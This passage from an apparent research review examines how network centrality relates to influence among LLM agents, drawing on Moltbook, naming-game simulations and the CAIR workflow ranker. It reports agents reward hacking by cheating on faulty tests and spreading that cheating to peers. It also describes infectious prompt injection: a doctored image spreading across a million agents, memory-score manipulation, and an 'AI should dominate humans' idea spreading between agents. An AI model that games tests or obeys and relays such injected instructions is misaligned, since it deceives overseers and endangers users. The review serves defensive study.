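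Li, Ma and colleagues found that the densest part of the network was a 49-core of 140 agents, less than 1% of the total, in which every agent had links to at least 49 of the others. This core included FinallyOffline and Editor-in-Chief, two of the most prolific commenters.

The measures diverge more when the graph isn't based on comments. Price and colleagues also linked agents that had posted in the same community, which produced about 32 million edges among 10,191 agents, largely because so many of them had posted in one general-purpose community. After the team thinned this graph, four agents were in the top ten for both degree and betweenness. Degree hardly distinguished the top ten, since the tenth agent scored 98% as high as the first. By betweenness, the third agent scored only 19% as high as the first.

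A scripted account can comment without reading anything, which limits all of these interpretations. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. When an account pastes the same cryptocurrency advertisement under a thousand posts, its out-degree is not evidence of what it has read.

### Rankings that change from day to day

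A defender who can't inspect every agent might keep a watch list of the most central ones. Moltbook's concentration makes this look promising, but the list may soon become outdated.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, analysed activity from the launch to February 8. They built a separate graph for each day, with an edge from each agent to those whose posts or comments it had responded to, and calculated each agent's PageRank. They sorted the scores, found the largest drop between one agent and the next, and counted the agents above it as supernodes. No day had more than nine supernodes, and the agents in that group changed from day to day. The share of PageRank held by the top ten agents also fell sharply after the first few days.

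This is consistent with the heavy tails, because a few agents can receive far more attention than the rest on any given day, even if they are different agents the next day. Some of the turnover may also come from how supernodes are defined. If the top three scores are 0.010, 0.009 and 0.005, the largest drop comes after the second agent, so there are two supernodes. If the second score falls to 0.007, the largest drop comes after the first agent, and the second is no longer a supernode even though it still ranks second.

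Rankings over a longer period look more stable. An agent called eudaemon_0 had the highest PageRank in the graphs of both Price and colleagues and Li, Ma and colleagues. It also received the most comments (4,462) over the whole period that Li, Li and Zhou studied. But comment totals can only grow, so they favour agents that did well early. The tenth-ranked agent received 2,841 comments, so a newcomer that attracted 2,000 in a single day would miss the top ten despite being one of the most widely read agents on the platform that day.

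Below first place, even the cumulative rankings differ. Only eudaemon_0, Senator_Tommy and Ronin appear in both top tens by PageRank. MoltReg came second for Li, Ma and colleagues but isn't in the top 20 of Price and colleagues, whose data end four days later. The four-day gap may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also collected different comments, and Price and colleagues weighted edges by the number of comments. A watch list can therefore change substantially below the first few names because of how researchers collect comments and weight edges.

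Li, Li and Zhou also asked the agents directly, in 45 posts written as a newcomer requesting accounts to follow, posts to read or a general introduction to the community. Only 15 posts got any comments, and only one got valid references to accounts or posts. The agents evidently had no common view of who was important, so a defender can't get a watch list by asking them.

For an open platform like Moltbook, it would make sense to recalculate the list at least daily and to keep a second, cumulative list. An agent that drops off the daily list may still deserve attention for a while, because others may have saved what it wrote. The list also can't be the only safeguard. The top ten agents in the table published by Li, Ma and colleagues together hold about 7% of all PageRank. That is roughly 160 times an equal share, but agents outside the top ten hold the other 93%.

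Turnover may be lower in other networks. If a company's software always sends tasks through one planning agent, that agent will be central every day. But turnover was also high in the Hugging Face incident, where others replaced the leading coordinator within days.

Changes to the platform can also reshape the graph. Agents on Moltbook regularly download an instruction file from the site and follow it, and Zerhoudi and colleagues traced several abrupt changes in activity to edits of such files. On February 11 and 12, for example, posting surged to almost 149,000 posts a day while comments fell below 10,000. A graph of comments from those days would be missing most of its usual edges, and an agent could lose its central position without doing anything differently.

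### Human operators and duplicate accounts

Moltbook was meant for AI agents only, but people shaped much of what happened there. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how operators write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. A security hole also let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) estimated from the timing of posts that 54.8% of the agents with at least five posts were under substantial human influence. The graphs therefore reflect the behavior of both people and software, and an agent may be a hub because it has an enthusiastic owner.

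This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what structure agents form by themselves. It matters less to a defender, because an agent that posts at its owner's request can still read a malicious post and follow its instructions.

Duplicate accounts are harder to set aside because they change the scores directly. Suppose that G's operator in the seven-agent example creates three new accounts that exchange messages only with G. G's degree rises from 2 to 5, and its betweenness rises from zero to 21 of 36 pairs, both the highest in the network. G now lies on every route between the new accounts and the six other original agents (18 pairs) and on every route among the new accounts themselves (3 pairs). This puts it ahead of E with 20 pairs and D with 18, though it has no new contact with anyone outside its operator's control. An operator can also spread one busy agent's activity over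 fifty accounts so that none of them ranks highly.

Li found this sort of distortion on a large scale. Four accounts, which acted within a second of one another, wrote about 32% of all comments in a two-week sample. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. Before the intervention, ranking agents by out-degree would have put these accounts at or near the top. In Li, Li and Zhou's data, the three most active commenters wrote about a quarter of all comments.

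The obvious remedy is to merge accounts with the same owner before calculating centrality. In the example, merging the new accounts with G restores the original scores. Moltbook asks a person to verify each agent by email and a post on X, so the company has some of the records it would need to do this. Researchers who work only from public posts and comments generally don't have those records, so their centrality scores apply to accounts rather than to independent participants.

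### How hubs arise among agents that choose their partners

The standard explanation for hubs is preferential attachment, in which nodes that already have many links are more likely to gain new ones. In the simplest version, a newcomer links to an existing node with a probability proportional to its degree:

P(i) = degree(i) / Σⱼ degree(j)

The degrees in the seven-agent example add up to 16, so a newcomer would pick C with probability 3/16, or 19%, and A with probability 2/16, or 12.5%. If it picks C, C's chance with the next newcomer rises to 4/18, or 22%. Repeating this process thousands of times produces a heavy-tailed degree distribution, even if all the nodes are equally good.

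Language models may favor well-connected agents even more strongly than preferential attachment does. In *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Flash choose links as a network grew. The resulting degree distribution looked more like the product of always linking to the most connected candidate than of preferential attachment. Under that rule, once C had gained its first newcomer, every later newcomer that saw the whole network would also choose C, and the network would grow into a star around it. But the model was given only each candidate's number of links, and agents that can read one another's work might choose differently.

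Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, grew networks in experiments with 100 agents, starting from four agents, two of each type. The types differed in their underlying model or in the role their prompt assigned. At each step, a program picked pairs of agents, and one agent in each pair sent the other a message arguing for a connection. The recipient then decided how much text, how many further rounds of conversation and how much reasoning effort to devote to the sender. These decisions became the weights of the edge.

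Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured an agent type's influence as the ratio of its outgoing to its incoming communication. When the types differed in capability, the stronger model usually became more influential, as GPT-4.1 did over GPT-4.1 mini. But prompts could outweigh capability. Agents told to explain answers gained more influence than agents told to verify them, and agents told to argue for a position gained more than agents told to argue against it, even when the verifiers and opponents ran on a stronger model. An attacker who can edit an agent's prompt might therefore be able to make it more central just by changing its role.

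The experiment supports preferential attachment less directly than its title suggests, because the program that picked the pairs already favoured the more prominent type. If one type had received 70% of all communication so far, the program would pick a recipient of that type roughly 70% of the time, with a small adjustment so that neither type disappeared. Some of the feedback was therefore built into the design, and the agents controlled only the weights. Within a type, the program picked agents at random, so an agent's own popularity gave it no advantage over others of its type. The results help explain why certain types of agent become central, but not why a particular agent, such as eudaemon_0, ends up far ahead of similar ones.

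Moltbook's data can't settle the question either. Price and colleagues divided agents into four equal groups by the date of their first post. Agents in the earliest group received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, and those in the latest received 1.9. Preferential attachment would produce such a gap, but so would other factors. The early agents had more time to collect votes and less competition, their owners may have been more skilled, and the platform may have promoted them. Price and colleagues also point to Moltbook's public vote counts and trending feeds, which direct agents to whatever is already popular. If the feed creates the hubs, changing how it sorts posts could make different agents the hubs.

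In the networks that Zhang and Krishnamurthy grew, both false claims and correct evidence spread to more agents when they started with central agents than when they started at the edge. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then reduced the weight of messages from the dominant type of agent to the other type. Answers generally improved if the dominant agents were less reliable than the others and got worse if they were more reliable.

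## Whether central agents drive the group's behaviour

Some defences treat an agent's position in the graph as a measure of its influence. *MAS-Shield* (2025), for example, adds up each agent's degree, betweenness and closeness (a score based on its distance from all the others) and audits the agents with the highest totals. This works only if central agents affect the group more than others do, which the graph alone can't show.

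Experiments that change an agent's behaviour and measure the effect on the group have given mixed results. In large simulated populations, agents at hubs changed the group by far the most. In one common type of workflow, though, centrality never identified the most influential agent.

### Agents that behave alike without influencing one another

Agents in contact often behave alike. This can look like influence when the cause is that they run on the same model, have the same instructions or read the same web page. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes conformity, where agents influence each other, from monoculture, where copies of one model fail on the same inputs. If a malicious web page compromises twenty agents that each visit it, the result looks like an outbreak, although no agent infected another.

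In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. In the first round, when the record was empty, 133 of 408 team agents (33%) cheated, compared with 7% of agents working alone.

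The cause was one sentence in the teams' instructions, which told agents their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. These agents had not yet seen any of each other's work, though an analyst who saw a third of a team cheat at once might look for a ringleader.

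Comparing the agents' agreement with the level expected by chance doesn't settle whether central agents drive the group's behaviour, because the result depends on how the analyst defines chance. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost disappear under a different baseline.

### Why contact records can't separate influence from similarity

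Sociologists faced this problem before AI agents existed. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate it with two friends, Joey and Ian, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing. Restraining Joey will help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences him.

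The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily, and the spread of behaviour along ties is called contagion. Shalizi and Thomas show that data on ties and behaviour generally can't separate contagion from homophily on a trait that nobody recorded. Let X be each person's unrecorded traits, A the tie between them, and Y what each person does. Even if Joey has no effect on Ian, this path connects their behaviour:

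Y(Joey, earlier) ← X(Joey) → A(Ian, Joey) ← X(Ian) → Y(Ian, later)

Joey's jump is evidence that he likes risks. Because he and Ian are friends, it is also evidence that Ian likes risks and is therefore more likely to jump. Two people's traits may be unrelated in the population as a whole but become related once the analyst looks only at pairs with a tie. Controlling for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove this association between their behaviour.

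Vaid's figures can show how large the effect might be among agents. Suppose half of a population has the sentence about acceptance in its instructions and cheats 44% of the time, while the other half cheats 6% of the time. The agents never see each other's code, but 90% of each agent's contacts are in its own half. A contact that cheated then has an 88% chance of having the sentence, so the agent itself has an 80.4% chance of having it. The agent's chance of cheating is 0.804 × 0.44 + 0.196 × 0.06, or 37%. If the contact did not cheat, the same calculation gives 21%. An analyst who didn't know about the sentence could easily mistake the gap between 37% and 21% for influence.

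Knowing the direction of ties doesn't solve the problem either. Some researchers had argued that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should mainly run from Joey to Ian, so a stronger statistical association in that direction would be evidence of contagion. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had no influence on one another. The association should have been stronger in the predicted direction about half the time, but it was stronger in that direction in about 77% of the simulations. The same bias could mislead studies of agents on a platform like Moltbook, where most links run one way and researchers may be tempted to use this test.

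It would help to record the hidden traits, or at least those that affect either the ties or the behaviour. A company that runs its own agents can do this far better than a sociologist, since it knows each agent's model and instructions, which an outsider with only message metadata usually doesn't. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) separates selection from influence statistically, and concludes that agents' contacts changed how they expressed gender over 16 weeks. By Shalizi and Thomas's argument, this conclusion depends on whether the recorded variables cover everything else that could have made linked agents change together.

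### What an intervention adds

In an experiment, the researcher decides what an agent sees or does, so hidden similarities between agents can't explain the result. Such experiments are difficult with people, but a researcher can give copies of the same AI agent different messages and compare what they do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) points out that researchers can also repeat the same query as often as necessary to estimate how likely each response is.

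In one of Vaid's experiments, agents saw a record with either no accepted cheats or one. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. Agents therefore do influence each other, though this influence is easy to misidentify. It also depends heavily on the recipient. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although a graph would show the same contact for all four models.

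Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is weaker evidence than the comparison above because he did not choose which agents would have cheating neighbours. But in similarly large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 159 agents cheated, so contact with cheating neighbours is the likely explanation. Some agents may have cheated in response to failure rather than copied a cheat, because seeing six honest teammates fail the test also raised cheating from zero to 14%. The task mattered too, since none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

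We can't tell from these networks whether hubs have more influence, because every agent had the same number of neighbours. Testing this would require an experiment in which some agents have many more neighbours than others.

### Conventions in populations of up to 100,000 agents

Passaro and colleagues used the naming game, in which two agents meet and each says one of two words, such as "tall" or "short". They gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers what both agents said in its last five meetings. The rules don't reward agreement across the whole population, but repeated meetings usually produce it.

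Querying a language model at every meeting would have cost too much, so the simulated agents followed policies that earlier researchers had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Those researchers had described every possible memory to each model and recorded its probability of choosing each word in a table. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are 1,365 possible memories. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word with the listed probability. The experiment covered 11 word pairs.

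Passaro and colleagues placed these agents on four kinds of network: a complete network, a random regular network in which every agent had exactly four links, and two networks in which the number of links varied but was at least four. With 10,000 agents, the heterogeneous network averaged 8.6 links per agent and its hubs had up to 100, while the near-homogeneous network averaged 4.8 and had few hubs.

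Agents usually agreed faster on denser networks. QwQ's agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree on the random regular network as on the complete one, depending on the word pair. The network changed which word won in only 2 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. In populations of 10,000, GPT-4o's agents settled on "she" rather than "he" in every run on the complete network, but on "he" in 95% of runs on the random regular network.

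Hubs settled on a word slightly earlier than agents with few links, but by then they had typically taken part in more than eight times as many meetings. Passaro and colleagues also reshuffled all the links before each meeting, so that agents kept their number of links but had no lasting neighbours. By the time 80% of meetings were successful, the hubs' lead was almost the same as without reshuffling. This suggests that the lead came from how often hubs met other agents rather than from who those agents were.

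### How many committed agents it takes

To test influence directly, Passaro and colleagues started with 10,000 agents that all agreed on one word, then replaced some with committed agents that always produced the other word. The critical fraction is the smallest share of committed agents that switched the population in at least half of 200 runs. For each network with hubs, they measured this fraction with the committed agents placed at the hubs, at random or at the least connected nodes. Testing four models on 11 word pairs, in both directions of change, gave 88 values for each placement.

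The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of the network's link ends that the median critical group holds. It is based on the networks' degree distributions and is not from the paper. Each link has two ends, so an agent with 50 links holds 50 link ends.

| Network | Placement | Median critical fraction | Mean critical fraction | Share of link ends at the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
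| Heterogeneous | Hubs | 2.6% | 9.0% | about 16% |
| Heterogeneous | Random | 16.0% | 21.1% | 16% |
| Heterogeneous | Least connected | 34.9% | 36.6% | about 17% |
| Near-homogeneous | Hubs | 6.4% | 14.5% | about 13% |
| Near-homogeneous | Random | 12.8% | 19.0% | 13% |
| Near-homogeneous | Least connected | 15.4% | 21.3% | about 13% |

On the heterogeneous network, it took about 260 committed agents at the hubs, 1,600 placed at random or 3,490 at the least connected nodes. Each of these groups holds roughly the same share of link ends, as do the groups on the near-homogeneous network. The simulation picks a link at random and has the agents at both ends play, so an agent's share of link ends is also its share of turns. Committed agents seem to need about the same share of turns wherever they are, and hubs get more turns each.

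Degree predicts influence well in this game partly because every link is equally active. If an agent with 100 contacts writes to most of them only once a month, unweighted degree would overstate its influence, and message counts would measure it better.

Passaro and colleagues also tried picking an agent at random and then one of its neighbours. Under that rule, a hub with 100 links would play roughly 9 times as often as an agent with 4, instead of 25 times. They report how agreement forms under this rule but give no results for committed agents. Hubs would probably keep an advantage, but a smaller one.

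### Differences between models

The three placements ranked in the same order in every condition, with some ties, but the number of committed agents needed varied enormously. With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to displace the less preferred word in six of nine word pairs, so the test couldn't clearly separate the placements. In 15 conditions with Llama, the starting agreement collapsed without any committed agents.

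With QwQ, by contrast, one of the two words in three of the word pairs was displaced only when committed agents made up almost 98% of the population, even if they occupied the hubs first. For the pair "young" and "old", the reverse change required committed agents at the hubs to make up less than 0.1% of the population. The influence of committed agents at the hubs therefore depended heavily on which word the model already favoured. Cases like these explain why the means in the table are higher than the medians.

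The effect of the network as a whole also depended on the model. With committed agents placed at random, Phi-4's preferred word fell to a median of 29% on the complete network and 13% on the random regular one. GPT-4o showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The difference was reversed for Llama, at 24% on the complete network and 31% on the random regular one. Testing agents on a complete network, where every agent can meet every other, would therefore overestimate the resilience of some sparse networks and underestimate that of others.

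Links can also matter for reasons other than their number. Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in complete networks of 1,000 or more, but they always reached agreement in the random regular and near-homogeneous networks. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the links before each meeting, the agents never agreed, so agreement depended on meeting the same few neighbours repeatedly.

### What a two-word game leaves out

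In this game an agent cannot argue, cite evidence or refuse to play, and it does not know who its partner is. Passaro and colleagues fixed the memory at five meetings and the number of words at two, and they note that changing either could affect the results. All the agents in a population follow the same policy, so only their position distinguishes the ordinary ones. This isolates the effect of position, but the game is a poor guide to how much position matters when agents have different models, instructions or permissions.

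The policies also assume that an agent responds the same way however many contacts it has. That assumption is reasonable in the naming game, where an agent remembers its recent meetings but never sees how many links it has. It may not hold on a social platform that displays how many of an agent's contacts have shared something.

Baumann and Starnini showed the model mistral:7b one of four political posts, told it that a certain number of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model almost never did. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same fraction, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, while one with 152 contacts needed only about 10%.

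They then used these responses to predict how far posts would spread in networks of 1,000 agents. Predictions that accounted for each agent's number of contacts closely matched simulations in which a language model made every decision. Averaging over the number of contacts made the predictions wrong, usually more so in networks with large hubs. No correction based on the network alone could fix the error, because it also depended on the post. For example, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post about gun rights, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

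An analyst would therefore need to measure how the agents respond, as well as map their links, to predict what a hub can do. Measuring the responses took about two million queries per post. The experiment used only one small model and one prompt, so the percentages probably won't carry over to other agents, but there is little reason to assume that those agents respond the same way regardless of how many contacts they see.

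### Replacing one agent's output

Many groups of agents, unlike those in the naming game, consist of a few agents with different jobs that together produce one answer. Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025) proposed the Counterfactual-based Agent Influence Ranker (CAIR), which ranks the agents in such a workflow by their influence on the answer.

CAIR first runs the workflow on a typical request and records what each agent produces. It then takes one agent and has a language model write a replacement for its output, as different as possible from the original but still a valid response to the agent's input. The rest of the workflow runs again with the replacement. CAIR repeats this for every agent and scores each one:

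output effect = change in final answer − F × change in the agent's own output

influence = 0.6 × output effect + 0.4 × change in workflow

CAIR measures how much a text changed by converting both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and taking 1 minus the cosine similarity of the lists. It measures the change in workflow by counting the agents that the replacement added, removed or moved in the running order. F is the share of the workflow still to run, including the agent itself, so it is 3/4 for the second of four agents. The subtraction is meant to avoid giving an agent a higher score merely because its replacement was unusually different.

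The formula favours agents near the end of a chain. Suppose each of four agents has its output replaced with one that differs from the original by 0.4. The last agent's output is the final answer, so its output effect is 0.4 − 1/4 × 0.4 = 0.3. The first agent would have to change the final answer by 0.7 to have the same output effect, since 0.7 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.3. But the formula isn't the only reason late agents ranked highly in chains. Giloni and colleagues found the same tendency with their reference ranking, which doesn't use the formula.

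CAIR reruns each request many times, so analysing one that activates J agents in turn requires up to J(J + 1)/2 agent activations, or 91 for 13 agents. The longest analysis, of a request that activated 13 agents, took about 24 minutes. Giloni and colleagues estimate that analysing 15 requests with 70 activations each would take about a week. To avoid keeping users waiting, CAIR analyses requests in advance and gives each new request the ranking of the most similar one already analysed.

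### Centrality compared with CAIR

Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR on 30 workflows that a language model generated for tasks such as suggesting gifts and planning trips. Ten were chains. Ten had an orchestrator, a central agent that decides which agent runs next, and ten had a router, which sends a request down one of three branches and plays no further part. The table shows how often each method's top-ranked agent matched the top agent in the reference ranking.

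| Workflow | CAIR | Eigenvector | Betweenness | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 35.0% | 48.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Orchestrator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 16.8% |
| Router | 93.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Overall | 76.1% | 49.3% | 43.0% | 15.9% |

The overall figures are simple averages of the three types, so CAIR's large lead comes entirely from the routers. In chains, eigenvector centrality was better at finding the top agent, though that advantage is not very certain because it comes from ten workflows with widely varying results. CAIR was much better at identifying the top two agents in chains, at 84% against 57%.

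The perfect scores for orchestrators are unsurprising, because these workflows are star-shaped and the central agent controls everything. The outer agents of a star all have the same centrality score, so centrality can't rank them. Neither centrality measure ever identified the top two agents correctly, while CAIR did so 65.5% of the time.

Centrality failed completely with routers because Giloni and colleagues calculated it from the workflow's design, which is the same for every request. If a holiday question goes to the branch for European trips, the agents in the other two branches do not affect the answer, however central they are in the design. A graph of the messages sent for that request would leave those agents out. The zeros are therefore strong evidence against relying on the design alone, but weaker evidence against analysing message records, which Giloni and colleagues did not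 test.

Giloni and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger workflow with a top-level supervisor, two team supervisors and five workers. Betweenness gave the same ranking whether the request needed research, writing or both. CAIR ranked the research supervisor second for a research request and the writing supervisor second for a writing request, as they had expected. They tried only three requests, but the example shows how an agent's influence can change with the request while the workflow's design stays the same.

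### How good the reference ranking is

No one knows the true influence of each agent in these workflows, so all the percentages above measure agreement with an estimate. To produce that estimate, Giloni and colleagues ran each workflow on 150 requests of each kind, measured how each agent changed the text it received, and trained a statistical model to predict the final answer from those changes. They then used SHAP, a standard method for explaining such models, to estimate how much each agent contributed to the predictions.

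The reference ranking is therefore based on correlations, while CAIR's is based on interventions. Because every agent in a workflow responds to the same request, the reference ranking is open to the kind of error that Shalizi and Thomas describe. If unusual requests lead both an early agent and the final writer to produce unusual text, the early agent may seem important even if the writer ignores its output. When the two rankings disagree, either could be wrong.

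Two checks suggest that CAIR is at least as good as the reference. The two rankings disagreed in 70% of the cases examined, and human reviewers preferred CAIR's in 58% of those. This is weak evidence, because there were only two reviewers, both researchers on the team, though neither had worked directly on CAIR. In a more practical test on nine workflows, Giloni and colleagues applied filters for toxic text only to the higher-ranked half of the agents. Compared with filtering every agent, the share of non-toxic outputs fell by about 5% with CAIR's ranking and by 11% with the reference ranking. Running time fell by a little over a quarter with either ranking.

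### Influence depends on the change

A ranking of influence also depends on how the researcher intervenes. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compares removing an agent, replacing its model and improving its prompt. The choice of intervention affected the results much more than the choice among four ranking formulas. For example, removing an agent that formats the final report could ruin the answer, while giving it a weaker model might make almost no difference. A defender worried about compromise should therefore test the effect of harmful output from an agent rather than the effect of removing it.

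Changing one agent at a time can also miss the influence of agents that duplicate each other's work. Suppose F and G both send E the same fact. If only one message is replaced, E still has the other, so the result may not change and both agents appear to have no influence. Shapley values avoid this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the group. F and G would each get half the credit. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a method called CAR, which uses Shapley values to divide credit among the steps of a run rather than among agents. It also describes C3, which keeps everything before an agent's decision the same, tries alternative messages from that agent and compares the results.

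All these methods require access to what the agents write and the ability to rerun them. Someone who has only metadata can calculate centrality but can't test whether it corresponds to influence.

### Why position matters in one setting and not the other

In the naming game, thousands of agents with the same policy meet repeatedly, and the outcome is what most of them end up doing. An agent with more links has more chances to affect others, who then affect their own neighbours. The agents don't differ in skill or purpose, so no such difference can outweigh this advantage.

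The workflows that Giloni and colleagues tested each had 5 to 11 agents with different jobs and produced a single answer. An agent may have only one incoming and one outgoing link and still determine that answer because it writes the final version. The order in which agents act can matter even when they are equally central. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a group of three agents that could all message one another. Interfering with the last speaker succeeded about twice as often as interfering with the second in two of eight comparisons, and there was little difference in the other six.

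The two experiments also intervened differently. A committed agent repeats the same word throughout the simulation, which gives a hub time to reach all its neighbours. CAIR replaces one output once, and later agents can undo the effect of that change, which helps explain why late agents were influential in chains.

Real groups can combine features of both. Moltbook has thousands of agents in repeated contact, but their owners give them different instructions. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents ran mostly on two models, but a few coordinators assigned work to many of the others. For groups like these, degree weighted by actual messages is a reasonable first guess at influence if the agents have similar jobs. If their jobs differ, an operator would do better to alter the outputs of a few agents in a test copy and see which changes affect the result.

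## Experiments on instructions that spread from agent to agent

An instruction spreads through a group only if each agent that follows it also passes it on in a form that the next agent will follow. Researchers began testing this in 2024 on models that are now long out of date, and several studies from 2026 use newer ones. In some experiments, an instruction from a single source reached nearly every agent, while in others it stopped after one or two hops. The results differ partly because of which agents could reach which others, and partly because of how readily each model followed the instruction.

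### The steps of transmission

Suppose that an infectious prompt has taken over C in the seven-agent example. It gets from C to E in four steps:

1. D reads the prompt, either in a message from C or in a file that C wrote.
2. D obeys it.
3. D repeats the prompt in a message, or stores it in a file or memory and repeats it later.
4. E reads what D wrote.

The cycle then starts again with E. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If D reads 90% of what C sends, obeys half the time and then repeats the prompt 60% of the time, the prompt has a 27% chance of getting through D. If the same figure applies to C and E, a prompt that A sends to C has about a 2% chance of getting through all three agents to G.

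The topology determines which agents can read each other's text. Whether agent D obeys and repeats the prompt depends on its model, instructions and memory. D can save the prompt on Monday and repeat it on Thursday, which makes the prompt's spread harder to trace in the message records.

*Mind Viruses* gives a rule of thumb for when a prompt keeps spreading. If an infected agent passes the prompt to a clean agent with probability p when they meet, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each one meets more than 1/p clean agents. If p is 27%, that means at least four clean agents. The rule ignores the shape of the network, which can raise or lower the threshold.

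### One image and a million agents

The idea that one compromised agent could infect almost all the others goes back to two papers from 2024. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated groups of up to one million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. They placed a doctored image, rather than a text prompt, in one agent's memory.

In every round, a program randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner chose an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer added the image to its own album. Albums held a fixed number of images, so each new one replaced the oldest. An agent recovered when its album dropped the harmful image, and agents with larger albums therefore stayed infectious for longer.

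If c(t) is the share of agents that carry the image in round t, this equation describes its growth:

c(t + 1) = (1 − γ) c(t) + β c(t) (1 − c(t)) / 2

Here β is the chance that a questioner with the image infects an answerer without it, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. The product c(t) (1 − c(t)) is the chance that a random pair has a carrier asking and a clean agent answering. The equation divides by 2 because there are half as many pairs as agents. Suppose 1% of agents carry the image, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. After one round, the share carrying it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 2, or about 1.3%.

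The image spreads if β is greater than 2γ, and the share of carriers then settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% in this example. Otherwise the image eventually disappears, however many agents had it at the start. The factor of 2 appears because a carrier can infect others only when it asks the questions, which it does in half of its meetings.

Gu and colleagues also worked out how many rounds, T, it takes to get from one carrier among N agents to a chosen share c*:

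T = 2/(β − 2γ) × [ln N + ln(c* (β − 2γ) / (β − 2γ − c* β))]

The number of rounds the infection needs grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers (β = 1 and γ = 0), making the group a thousand times larger, say from a million agents to a billion, adds about 14 rounds (2 × ln 1000).

In Gu and colleagues' simulation with a million agents, almost all carried the image after 27 to 31 rounds. That is faster than the equation allows, since reaching 99% would take about 37 rounds even with β = 1 and γ = 0. The equation is a better guide to how the time grows with group size than to the exact number of rounds.

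The number of rounds grew logarithmically with the number of agents because agents were paired at random. Any agent could meet any other in any round, so carriers kept meeting clean agents until few were left. If the agents had been arranged in a ring and talked only to their two neighbours, the image could have spread by at most one agent per round in each direction, so reaching a million agents would have taken at least 500,000 rounds.

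The value of β, on the other hand, was high because all the agents ran on the same model, LLaVA-1.5. They had different names, genders and personalities, but an image that worked on one of them worked on nearly all. A group that mixes several models would probably have a lower average β, and an image that infects only some of the models might never spread.

### Chains and a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari showed that ordinary text could spread in a similar way between agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They first tested chains like the document-processing application described earlier, with both global and local messaging. These two settings form different networks, even though the agents act in the same order. Under global messaging, every agent has an edge to every later one, so an injected instruction reaches the writer at the end of the chain even if the three agents in between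 ignore it.

Under local messaging, the instruction moves down the chain only if each agent repeats it. If each of the first four agents repeats it 80% of the time, the writer receives it in 41% of runs (0.8⁴). Lee and Tiwari still found the chains highly susceptible in this setting, so withholding the full history from agents wasn't enough to protect them.

They also built a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, much as in *Agent Smith*. These agents stored memories of their conversations and gave each memory a score, which affected whether they recalled it later. The infection died out unless the prompt also manipulated that score. An agent that read and obeyed the prompt couldn't pass it on unless it recalled the prompt in its next conversation. A record of who talked to whom would look much the same whether the infection spread through the town or died out.

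### Ten hops with newer models

Among the newer studies, *Mind Viruses* gives the most detail on where transmission fails. It tests whether agents adopt an idea or goal from another agent and then recruit others. The study used an automated search to find messages that spread well, so its results show what a persistent attacker might achieve rather than what agents typically do.

In one of their experiments, the researchers put six coding agents in a team with a shared workspace and a list of programming tasks. They gave one agent an idea to spread and allowed it only to message the others. At the end they checked the other agents' memory files and counted an agent as infected only if its file clearly advocated the idea.

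When the first agent could message all five others, the idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash. It did not spread among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Every team had the same links, so the difference must come from the models. The content also mattered, because teams of Claude Haiku 4.5 took up a passion for protecting whales.

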